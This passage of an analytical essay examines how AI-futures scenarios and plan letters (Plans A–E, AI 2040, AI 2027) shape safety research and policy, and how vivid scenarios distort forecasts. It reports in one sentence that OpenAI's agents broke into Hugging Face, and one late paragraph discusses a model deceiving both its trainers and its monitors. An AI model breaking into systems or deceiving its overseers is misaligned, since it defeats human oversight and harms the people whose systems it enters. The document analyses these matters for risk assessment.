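He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. An earlier essay, *Ten people on the inside*, drew on conversations with him and sorted AI companies in a similar way. It began with companies so cautious that the total risk would be minimal if every developer behaved like them, but described this as unlikely because of competition.

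Greenblatt recommended working mainly on Plans C and D. In both, people have to get useful safety research out of AI systems quickly, then hand the rest of the work over to those systems and hope they are trustworthy enough. This makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. Under Plan E, there is so little safety effort to direct that he would focus on creating more political will.

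A simple calculation illustrates this advice. Suppose Plan D has a 40% chance of happening and Plan A has a 5% chance. Both figures are within the ranges that Greenblatt and four colleagues later gave for similar plans, as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). A technique that cuts the takeover risk under Plan D by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%, would reduce the overall risk by 0.40 × 4.5, or 1.8 percentage points. Removing all of the 7% risk under Plan A would reduce the overall risk by only 0.05 × 7, or 0.35 points.

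This calculation treats political will as fixed. If campaigners could shift five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, they would reduce the overall risk by 0.05 × (45 − 7), or 1.9 points, slightly more than the technique would. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A from 7% to about 19%, which cuts the campaigners' gain to 1.3 points. With either estimate, the choice between research and campaigning depends on which is easier, and the table of plans doesn't show that.

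People in AI safety now use Greenblatt's plan letters, for example when discussing how to get from Plan D to Plan A. *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, uses a modified version of the scheme. There is much less evidence that the scheme has led researchers to change jobs or companies to give their safety teams more computing power.

### Research agendas that start from assumptions

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers four futures that differ in what governments do. Countries might build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use them. The United States might run a national project to get ahead and stay ahead. Governments might regulate lightly and leave development to companies. Or rival countries might hold one another back by threatening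 to sabotage any project that gets too far.

Barnett and Scher drew research questions from each trajectory, mostly about what would have to be true for it to end well. A threat to sabotage a project can deter it only if rivals can see how far the project has got, so one question is how visible AI progress is to foreign intelligence agencies. A halt requires someone to track the specialised chips used for training, so another question is how to find and monitor them. A researcher could work on either question without accepting the rest of the paper.

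They concluded that only the halt keeps the danger acceptably low, and recommended preparing for one. Their institute was calling for a halt before they wrote the paper, so analysing the four trajectories probably affected how it organised its research more than which goal it chose. Greenblatt also thinks international cooperation is the safest course, but he advises most people to prepare for a world without it. The two analyses share similar views about which future is best but have produced nearly opposite research priorities, mainly because one works towards the best trajectory and the other prepares for a likelier one.

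Google DeepMind listed the assumptions behind its safety research in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It assumes that developers will keep using roughly today's methods, that AI will not stop improving at the human level, and that nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive. It allows for the possibility that AI research will speed up as AI does more of it. It also assumes approximate continuity, meaning that AI's abilities won't leap ahead without a matching increase in computing power or research effort.

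These assumptions shape DeepMind's approach to safety. It favours measures that it could put into use quickly, because the date is uncertain, and it wants AI to help with the safety work, because progress may speed up. The assumption of continuity matters most, because if it holds, researchers can learn something about next year's models by testing safeguards on today's. If abilities did leap ahead, a safeguard that had worked on every earlier model might fail on the first dangerous one.

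DeepMind's list of assumptions is good evidence of how it justifies its research agenda, but weaker evidence of how it chose that agenda. The laboratory had worked for years on several of the same methods, such as using AI to help people supervise other AI, before it published the list. A company can choose assumptions that justify the research it is already doing. To show that an assumption had guided its choices, DeepMind would have to name a project that it started or dropped because of that assumption.

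Anthropic did something similar in March 2023, using the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases that Convergence Analysis later borrowed for its grid. In the optimistic case, existing methods would be nearly enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate case, safety would take much difficult research. In the pessimistic case, nobody could solve the problem in time, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn the world. Anthropic did not know which case was true, so it planned a mix of research, including work to find out.

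In practice, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 and revised since, now largely determines what the company must do. It ties safeguards to what each model turns out to be able to do. This is easier to apply than a judgement about how hard safety is in general, because a company can test whether a model helps people make weapons. But the company cannot tell from such tests whether it is in the pessimistic case, in which its safeguards would eventually fail however carefully it applied them.

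### Testing a policy by writing it out

AI Futures Project tests policies with a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. If they can't, that is a strong reason to doubt the proposal. A plausible scenario doesn't show that the policy is good, but it is reasonable to refuse to consider a proposal that lacks one.

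The group admits that the method has drawbacks. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for a busy official. Writers may also become more confident because they have worked out many details, even though the parts they skipped are still just as confusing. A person who has vividly imagined one future also tends to find it more likely, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic.

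The best example of the method changing anybody's mind is the American-Chinese pause described earlier, where the writers realised that neither country had the technology to check that the other was complying. Outsiders can see some of the effects of this discovery. *AI 2040* has a supplement on verification, and Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's six co-authors, led research on the subject, according to Hamamoto. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo urged people who understand computer hardware to build the missing verification devices. The team estimates that the first set would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

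Other researchers had been writing about how to verify agreements on AI since at least 2023, and the writers would have learned that the technology was missing if they had read that work. In this case, scenario scrutiny did roughly what a good literature review would have done. Its advantage may be that writers take a problem more seriously when it has just made their own plot fail than when they have only read about it.

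The method also did not reveal a problem in the finished scenario. Hardly anything important happens in *AI 2040* until the United States and China reach a deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that this was probably his main regret. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because a working domestic system would make a deal with China easier and American voters want regulation whatever China does. He has also argued that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too.

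The team had spent about a year on the scenario without settling on this. Kokotajlo credited the change partly to a critique by Richard Ngo, who argued that *AI 2040* reinforces the idea of a race with China when it should say that nobody can win one. Hamamoto reports that the team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation the same month. Writing the plan out in detail therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving critics something specific to criticize.

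Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and play war games in which somebody tries to make each plan fail. He told Lawfare about an exercise the Japanese navy ran before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know they were coming, and then lost the real battle in much the same way. The example also shows that planners can ignore a weakness that a war game exposes.

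### What Plan A assumes

*AI 2040* is the AI Futures Project's attempt to test a complete policy this way. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Companies stop training new models, but people can keep using existing ones.

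Hamamoto explains that within a year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power for AI. Research then restarts in data centres where foreign auditors can watch. Companies publish how they train their models, but conversations with customers stay private. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in every field in 2035, and the countries hold it there for several years while they work on making more capable systems safe. In 2040 they cautiously move beyond that level.

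A long pause creates its own danger because factories keep making chips. If the deal collapses, countries can race much faster than they could have before it. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this build-up "dry tinder". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much might make it ten times as fast. The team proposes making new data centres easy to destroy. Both governments would have switches that could disable them, and each country would put its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia.

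The plan therefore needs a good deal to go right:

- Superintelligence has to be close enough to justify the trouble.
- An American president has to want a deal, and China has to accept one.
- Verification technology has to be ready in time, which *Introducing Plan A* puts at one to two years.
- The deal has to survive for about a decade.

The last condition looks less likely to hold than the technical ones. Based on its modelling, the team estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens by then. Alexander cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left after barely two years, as a warning about how quickly such deals can end.

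The authors compared Plan A with other things the United States might do. Eli Lifland, one of the six, estimated the chance that people would avoid an AI takeover under each, and five of the authors estimated how likely each was to happen. Hamamoto gives these figures:

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: a verified international slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
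| B: sabotage China and use the extra lead for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses some of its lead for safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

They also describe a Plan S, in which countries stop the development of more capable AI altogether. They prefer Plan A because they doubt a complete halt would last.

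Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 28% under Plan A and 75% under Plan D, but he is not at all confident in the precise numbers. His colleagues' estimates differ enough to justify that caution. Greenblatt's latest figures are about 19% and 45%, and Kokotajlo cites a risk of total catastrophe of roughly 15% under Plan A. They agree that an international slowdown is much safer than a race, but Lifland thinks it would reduce the risk by 47 percentage points and Greenblatt by about 26. That difference matters to a politician deciding how much money or popularity to give up for such a deal.

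Lifland is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. His figures assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029, and they are medians across better and worse ways of carrying it out. A median gives little information about the worst cases, such as a deal that fails after five years and leaves many new chips behind. The authors have a similar worry about Plan B, that a government might carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown it was meant to make possible.

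### How people received it

Plan A's authors did not expect Washington to adopt it. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look* (2026), even to an audience that will probably not listen. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander adds an argument borrowed from the economist Milton Friedman, that major political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. On this view, the plan could be useful even if officials ignored it for years, so it would prove very little if the plan had had no effect so far.

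Plan A is worked out mainly for a world in which superintelligence is close, and many critics rejected that starting point. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, think that AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology, in which case Plan A would delay valuable inventions for nothing. One of them doubted that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, would exist if governments had slowed AI down ten years earlier. Another asked how the team would adapt the plan if progress was slower than expected, which is a fair question for people who are unsure of their own timelines.

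Another sceptic, who does not expect AI to transform the economy, offered a compromise. He promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI raised annual growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or created security threats far worse than those of mid-2026. This is probably the most productive response a sceptic could make to a conditional analysis, because he commits to act if the scenario begins to come true without having to believe in it now. However, an agreement that needs years of preparation would have to be under way before growth reached 10%.

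Readers also objected to the politics. One Astral Codex Ten reader called it a fantasy to assume that the United States makes only good decisions, and asked which president could win enough trust from both parties to make the deal. Others worried about who would hunt for illegal data centres and how many innocent people would suffer in the search. A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project launch announcement thought the authors had missed an obvious possibility, that the American government would take over the AI companies. He argued that politicians who came to believe superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous would hardly leave it in private hands.

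That last objection is the authors' own test applied to their scenario. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and voters fear the companies that make it. A candidate who promised to nationalise those companies would have a simple and probably popular message. The authors could answer that nationalisation would make a monopoly more likely, which is one of the things they most want to prevent. That is a reason not to nationalise, but it doesn't show that a government following its incentives would refrain.

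Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas and interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said that he would assign *AI 2040* to his students and have them test their own ideas in the same way. According to Hamamoto, the team published a one-page summary for policymakers in September, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The testimony shows that some senators wanted to hear from him, but not that any of them changed a vote or a bill. He was already well known before *AI 2040* came out, so they may have wanted to hear from him anyway.

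Soon after *AI 2040* was published, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking for governments to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging, because the companies seemed to be rejecting Plan D, but he did not claim credit for it. The timing does not show that *AI 2040* influenced the petition, although some signatories had probably read it. Establishing a connection would require asking them what persuaded them to sign.

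An accident may well have influenced policy more than the scenario has. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If the break-in changed his estimates, it will probably also sway officials more than a scenario they have never read. The scenario could still affect which policies officials turn to afterwards, as Friedman's argument suggests, but that influence would be hard to detect until a government chose something close to Plan A over a simpler alternative.

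### Who read *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* has the best-documented readership of any recent scenario. Rodriguez and Cox say millions of people have read it, and they and Axios both name Vice President JD Vance as a reader. Vance mentioned it himself in an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

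In *AI 2027*, the race with China pushes the leading American company to take the risks that end in disaster. Vance treated the same race as a reason the United States might be unable to stop. He may have reached that view long before he read the scenario, or the scenario may have strengthened it, so little can be inferred from the fact that he read it. Ngo's complaint about *AI 2040* applies here too. A story meant to warn about a race can also persuade readers that the race is real and that their side had better win.

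The effect on other people who write about the future is clearer. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says it gathered informal feedback for its own scenarios by connecting with the *AI 2027* project. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario *Europe 2031* was clearly inspired by his team's work, although he doesn't agree with everything in the scenario. The AI Futures Project decided to attempt a second large scenario partly because the first had reached so many people.

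The accuracy of *AI 2027* has also made people more willing to listen to its authors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls its predictions remarkably accurate so far. He adds that Greenblatt, who joined the team for *AI 2040*, came second out of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress. A good forecasting record is a sensible reason to take someone's next forecast seriously, but it is weaker evidence that their policy advice is good, because predicting how fast AI will improve at programming takes different skills from predicting what would persuade China to accept American inspectors.

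A vice president read *AI 2027* and people in Washington discussed it, but no one has documented a government action that resulted from it. Showing such a link would require evidence such as a memo that cites the scenario, or an official who can say which decision it changed. Such evidence often takes decades to come out, if anyone wrote it down.

### A scenario and a fall in share prices

A scenario from February 2026 seemed to have a much faster effect. Citrini Research, a small firm that writes for investors, and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional report dated June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and businesses that depended on their spending then cut more jobs. Unemployment passes 10% and share prices fall by more than a third. The authors said it was a scenario, not a prediction.

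American share prices fell about 1% the next trading day, and many news reports blamed the scenario. Shares in companies it had named as likely victims, including DoorDash and American Express, fell considerably further than the market.

The attribution is doubtful for the market as a whole. Investors were also reacting to new uncertainty about American tariffs that day. IBM's shares had one of the largest falls, about 13%, but that followed Anthropic's announcement that its AI could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that is important to IBM's business. Shares in software companies had already been falling for weeks because of similar fears about AI. The market could easily have fallen 1% even if Citrini had published nothing.

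The case that the scenario moved share prices is stronger for the companies it named, since there is no obvious reason why tariffs would hurt a food-delivery service more than a manufacturer. A careful study would compare each named company with similar ones that the scenario left out. If DoorDash's shares fell by much more than those of other delivery firms, the scenario probably moved their price. Even then, investors may not have believed the scenario, because someone who thought it was nonsense but expected others to panic would also have had a reason to sell.

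The change in share prices still comes closer to outside evidence of changed behaviour than anything available for *AI 2027*, because the prices are public and moved within a day. But few scenario authors would want this kind of influence. A trader who sells DoorDash shares and buys them back a week later has not prepared for mass unemployment. A lasting effect would look more like a bank changing its lending rules or a finance ministry planning for lost tax revenue.

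### Money that follows a scenario

It is easier to find funders who have paid for scenarios than funders who have acted on them. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project says that most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Like Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to Hanson, this shows that some funders think such work is worth doing, but not that a scenario changed their other spending.

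Alexander comes closest to describing such a case. He writes in *Introducing Plan A* that he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the verification technology the plan relies on. He worked on the scenario himself, so he knew how much depended on that technology. But he doesn't name the organisations, give the amounts, or say whether he would have recommended the grants without the scenario. Many other proposals for international agreements on AI also include verification, so a funder could easily support it without having read *AI 2040*.

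The same doubt applies to two dangers that researchers analysed in detail in 2025. One is a coup in which a small group uses AI to seize power without needing soldiers or officials to cooperate. The other is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their economy and government as AI takes over more of the work, even though no AI rebels. A scenario, a colleague or the news may have persuaded a funder to support research on either danger, and outsiders can't tell which it was unless the funder says.

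Funders could easily show how an analysis affected a grant by naming it in the grant announcement and stating what the money would otherwise have paid for. Open Philanthropy did part of this when it published its reasons for supporting Hanson.

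## What goes wrong when a scenario is relied on too much?

Citrini said that its account of 2028 was not a prediction, but some investors may have sold shares because of it. A detailed account of a possible future can make that future seem more likely to readers, even if they learned nothing new from the account. Readers who keep relying on the account may start to treat it as the expected future, make plans that work only if it comes true, and stop studying alternatives.

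### Vivid stories seem more likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe a test they gave to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, even though every future that contains both events also contains the suspension.

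Students made the same mistake. One group typically put the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, while another typically put the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

Some psychologists think that people in these experiments often misread the question. Someone might take the statement that mentions only diplomatic relations to mean a suspension without an invasion, which could well be less likely than a suspension with one. Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that applies the results to futurists, points out that this misreading can't explain the Istanbul result. Each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so nobody had a reason to read the shorter one as ruling out an invasion.

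Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely, and that high conditional probability raised the forecasters' estimates of both happening. Readers of a conditional analysis are especially prone to this error because the whole analysis is an argument for the conditional probability. In the earlier example of a government taking control of an AI company, a reader who finds the 40% persuasive may partly forget that the probability of the whole story is 8%.

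The forecasters' estimates differed by only a third of a percentage point, but this could still affect a decision. If a precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above 0.3%, an official would take it after reading about the invasion but not after reading the plain statement.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without an explanation of how it would come about. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Having to explain the result as well made no difference. The effect was less consistent in a second experiment, in which 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football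 team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Imagining an event can affect behaviour too. Gregory and colleagues reported in 1982 that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. Repetition can strengthen the effect on belief. This is a particular problem for scenario writers, who may spend a year with the same story.

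### What scenarios did to experts

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested consultants' long-standing claim that imagining a wider range of futures makes people less overconfident. He asked experts to imagine various ways that Canada might break up and that Japan's economy might develop. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes in Canada added up to 158%.

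The exercise made the experts' forecasts less accurate because they had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. It did the most harm to specialists who think flexibly, whom Tetlock calls "foxes". Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing strange possibilities protected them.

Dividing every answer by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it would fully correct the answers only if the exercise had inflated every probability in the same proportion. The exercise probably inflates the probability of a possibility with a memorable story more than that of "something else happens", so the former would still be too high after the correction.

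Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found a different pattern. In their workshops at three American transport agencies, experts judged investments such as roads and ports over a 30-year horizon. At the first two agencies, they judged each investment before seeing any scenario, again after spending a morning on one scenario, and again after hearing about all of them.

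At an ocean port, 288 of 404 judgements changed after the morning session. The direction of the change depended on how well the investment had done in the scenario:

| How the investment did in the scenario | Judgements that changed | Share that became more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% |
| Neither | 156 | 48% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% |

The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of expert, so earlier opinions are unlikely to explain this. Two experts with similar views could therefore leave the morning session with different advice about the same railway because they had been assigned different scenarios. But the table may exaggerate the effect. The experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful, and an expert who had come to favor a project for some other reason would tend to vote for it as well. The study also had no control group,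 and some people would have changed their answers between two questionnaires anyway.

At the port, experts who had been completely certain about an investment changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% across all judgements. A scenario therefore has the least effect on the people whose views planners most want it to unsettle.

Hearing about all the scenarios did not change the experts' overall confidence, which averaged 81% at the port both before and after, but it did make them more interested in keeping their options open. At a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. Support for a more flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%.

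These results are compatible with Tetlock's, because he asked how likely events were and Phadnis and colleagues asked what an agency should do. A set of scenarios could easily make people's probability estimates less accurate and still improve their plans. If so, organisations should use scenarios to choose and test plans, and estimate probabilities some other way.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) provides some evidence about alternatives to relying on scenarios. In a large forecasting tournament, the researchers gave randomly chosen forecasters about 45 minutes of training. One group learned to generate more possible futures and to check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes did not add up to more than 100%. A second group learned to work from the frequency of similar past events and to average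 several estimates. In the first year, both groups forecast better than people with no training, but the second group did best.

The differences were modest. Mellers and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 2 for the worst possible ones. In the first week of questions that stayed open for at least a month, people working alone scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. Most questions were about events a few months away, so the results may not apply to forecasts about the 2030s. Still, the results suggest that scenarios do less harm to people who know about Tetlock's adding-up problem.

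Tversky and Kahneman also found an easy way to reduce conjunction errors, which is to ask for numbers of cases instead of probabilities. An analyst could ask readers to picture 1,000 possible futures and say how many contain the final event, then how many contain both that event and every step of the story leading to it. Readers can then see fairly easily that the second number can't be larger. As another precaution, the analyst could ask people for their probabilities before they read the scenario.

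### How a high-emissions scenario became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is a greenhouse gas pathway that climate scientists have used since about 2011. In it, human activity adds 8.5 watts of heating to each square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100, the most of the four pathways in its set. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, notes that scientists developed it as a high-emissions scenario, but that researchers and journalists widely described it as business as usual.

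Because of the label, people treated a severe case as the expected one. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that, by 2019, a sizeable portion of recent studies on the effects of climate change had focused on RCP8.5. Researchers had also begun to criticise its assumptions, especially that coal use would expand dramatically.

The same calculation can be useful or misleading depending on how it is labelled. Suppose a study finds that the sea would flood a power station under RCP8.5. An engineer can use this to check whether the station would survive an unusually bad future. But if the study labels the result "business as usual", a finance ministry may budget for the flood as the most likely outcome, leaving less money for more likely heatwaves.

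In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked scientists to stop presenting the worst-case climate scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They argued that it was meant to explore an unlikely future in which nobody tried to limit emissions, and that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that its total emissions were within 1% of the historical total, and thought it would remain the best match until mid-century. According to TABLE's summary of the same title, they compared the four pathways with two projections, one based on climate policies already in force and one that added policies governments had announced. They considered RCP8.5 especially useful for studying physical risks over the next few decades.

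A close match with past totals is weak evidence about 2100, because different growth rates take a long time to produce very different totals. Suppose one pathway's emissions grow by 1% a year from 2005 and another's by 2%. Their cumulative emissions differ by less than 9% by 2020, but by 2100 the faster pathway emits more than two and a half times as much each year. The comparison also depends on which pathways are available. In the newer set, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, two milder scenarios fit near-term emissions much better than the successor to RCP8.5 does.

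Other climate scientists worried about the correction itself. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) pointed out that Hausfather had recently made a similar argument that business as usual would lead to about 3°C of warming, the bottom of the usual 3–5°C range. A newspaper article had then relied on it while dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts. A more realistic scenario can therefore become a misleading default too, if readers take its central estimate to mean that nothing worse will happen.

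Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, did not object to dropping the phrase "business as usual" but doubted this would achieve much. He was right that a new label doesn't change the physics, but a label can influence which pathway thousands of researchers choose and what a mayor believes after reading one of their abstracts.

Climate modellers have since changed the scenarios as well as the language. The highest pathway designed for their next round of model comparisons has lower emissions than RCP8.5, because cheaper renewable energy and existing policies have made emissions that high implausible. This correction came well over a decade after the original pathway. Studies that used RCP8.5 still circulate, and readers have to know this history to interpret them.

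### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

A title, like a label, can make a scenario the default. *AI 2027* is named after the year its team thought most likely, although Kokotajlo's median was 2028. If 2027 has a 20% chance and no other year has more than 15%, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that the event happens in another year or never.

The AI Futures Project calls anchoring too much on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. It also warns that readers can't tell from a story which details matter to its conclusions, so debates can get lost in minor ones. For example, critics might argue over a fictional company's data centre, which may not affect the argument about AI takeover, and neglect the forecast of when AI can do its own research, on which most of the story's timing depends.

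Some of the most detailed criticism did concern timing. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal examined one of the models behind the forecast. It followed the length of task that AI systems could complete, and in one version each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the doubling before. If the next doubling takes T months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is:

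T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With T at five months, the curve reaches infinity in 50 months, whether AI can now do tasks that take a minute or a day. Because the forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today, it needs a strong argument for the shape of its curve.

Kokotajlo's team accepted some of titotal's corrections and later published a new model. They also argued that the curve must eventually bend upwards, because an AI that can do tasks of any length effectively has an infinite task length. This is a reasonable argument that growth will speed up at some point, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has started, or that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last instead of 2% less.

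The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on different grounds. In 2025 they described AI as a "normal technology", and they expect it to spread through the economy over decades, mainly because organisations are slow to change how they work. *AI 2027* depends less on fast adoption than it might seem to, because its crucial events happen inside a company that uses AI to improve AI. A sceptic therefore has to argue that AI research will also hit bottlenecks, such as experiments that take weeks to run.

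In early 2026, Kokotajlo's team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on measurable quantities had been roughly 65% as fast as in the story. At that rate, something the story places 24 months after publication would happen after about 37 months. This is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, and much better than many critics would have expected. But the year in the title is now probably too early even by the team's own estimate. The grade also covers the least controversial part of the story. Predictions about how well AI will write software can be accurate even if those about what goals a superhuman system will adopt are completely wrong.

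The simplest fix would have been to change the title or print a range of dates under it, so that people who never opened the notes would still see the range.

### Plans that need everything to go right

Someone who takes a scenario as the expected future can build a plan on it one step at a time. Suppose a plan needs eight things to go right, and each has a 90% chance whatever happens to the others. The chance that all eight do is:

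0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

A plan with eight steps can be likely to fail even when each step is likely to succeed. If the planner was slightly too optimistic and each step really has an 85% chance of success, the plan succeeds only 27% of the time.

Scenarios make this mistake hard to notice. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios will favour a success that follows from a series of likely steps over a failure that could happen in any of many unlikely ways. In the example, the plan fails 57% of the time, but no single cause of failure has more than a 10% chance. Someone who writes the most plausible next event at each step will end up with a story in which the plan works.

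Planners make matters worse when they assume something because the alternative seems hopeless. For example, a researcher may assume that AI companies will agree to slow down because her safety method would otherwise take too long to be useful. In 2022 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned people in AI safety against this habit. He thought that people who allow themselves one convenient but unlikely assumption seldom stop there, and end up planning for a world that is no longer much like the real one.

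A single assumption of this kind can be legitimate. If companies have a 20% chance of slowing down, and the researcher's method would be extremely useful if they did, she may be right to work on it. But suppose she then finds that the method also requires models whose reasoning people can read and a government willing to enforce the result. If each has a 20% chance given what she has already assumed, the method matters in only 0.8% of futures. She has to weigh its benefit against that probability, rather than treat her earlier assumptions as certain each time she adds another.

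Different people's assumptions may also conflict. One laboratory may plan for a world where safety is easy but competition is fierce, and another for a world where safety is hard but governments cooperate. Both plans can be sensible, but even together they do not cover a world where safety is hard and competition is fierce.

The calculation for the eight-step plan can be too pessimistic, because it treats the conditions as independent. Suppose they all depend partly on whether the people in charge are competent. There is an 80% chance that they are, in which case each step has a 98% chance. Otherwise each has a 58% chance. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight succeed is now:

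0.8 × 0.98⁸ + 0.2 × 0.58⁸ ≈ 0.68

Treating related stages as independent can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth is well above 50%. Critics of an AI scenario should therefore estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened.

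Backups also raise the odds. If each of the eight steps has a backup that works half of the time when the step fails, each step's chance of success rises from 90% to 95%, and the whole plan's from 43% to 66%. Google DeepMind's safety plan has some protection of this kind. The company tries to train models not to pursue harmful goals, and adds monitoring and other restrictions in case the training fails.

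Correlation between failures helps a plan that needs every part to work, but it harms one that relies on backups. Suppose training and monitoring each have a 70% chance of working. If they fail independently, at least one works 91% of the time. But a model capable of deceiving its trainers may also deceive its monitors. If monitoring fails in half of the cases where training has failed, the chance that at least one works drops to 85%, and if the two always fail together, the backup adds nothing. The most useful backup is one that would still work despite whatever made the main plan fail, such as an agreed way to shut the system down that doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals.

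Some people in AI safety therefore recommend listing several actions that depend on different conditions, then looking for a fallback within each, instead of working out one long route in detail. If three routes are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds, which is as good as the eight-step plan with all its backups. But splitting a budget among three routes may make each of them weaker. Someone who needs to build something large and expensive, such as a secure data centre, may do better to build one properly than to start three.

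### One story gets most of the attention

People may also neglect other scenarios because one has become so familiar. Once people in a field know a scenario's characters and dates, researchers and officials can refer to them without explanation, but anyone who wants to discuss a different future has to explain it first. The familiar scenario therefore gets more work, even when nobody has decided that it deserves more.

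The history of RCP8.5 shows one problem with relying too much on a scenario. Researchers had a good reason to keep using it, because they could compare their results with many earlier ones. But people learned less from each new RCP8.5 study about the moderate futures that governments were more likely to face.

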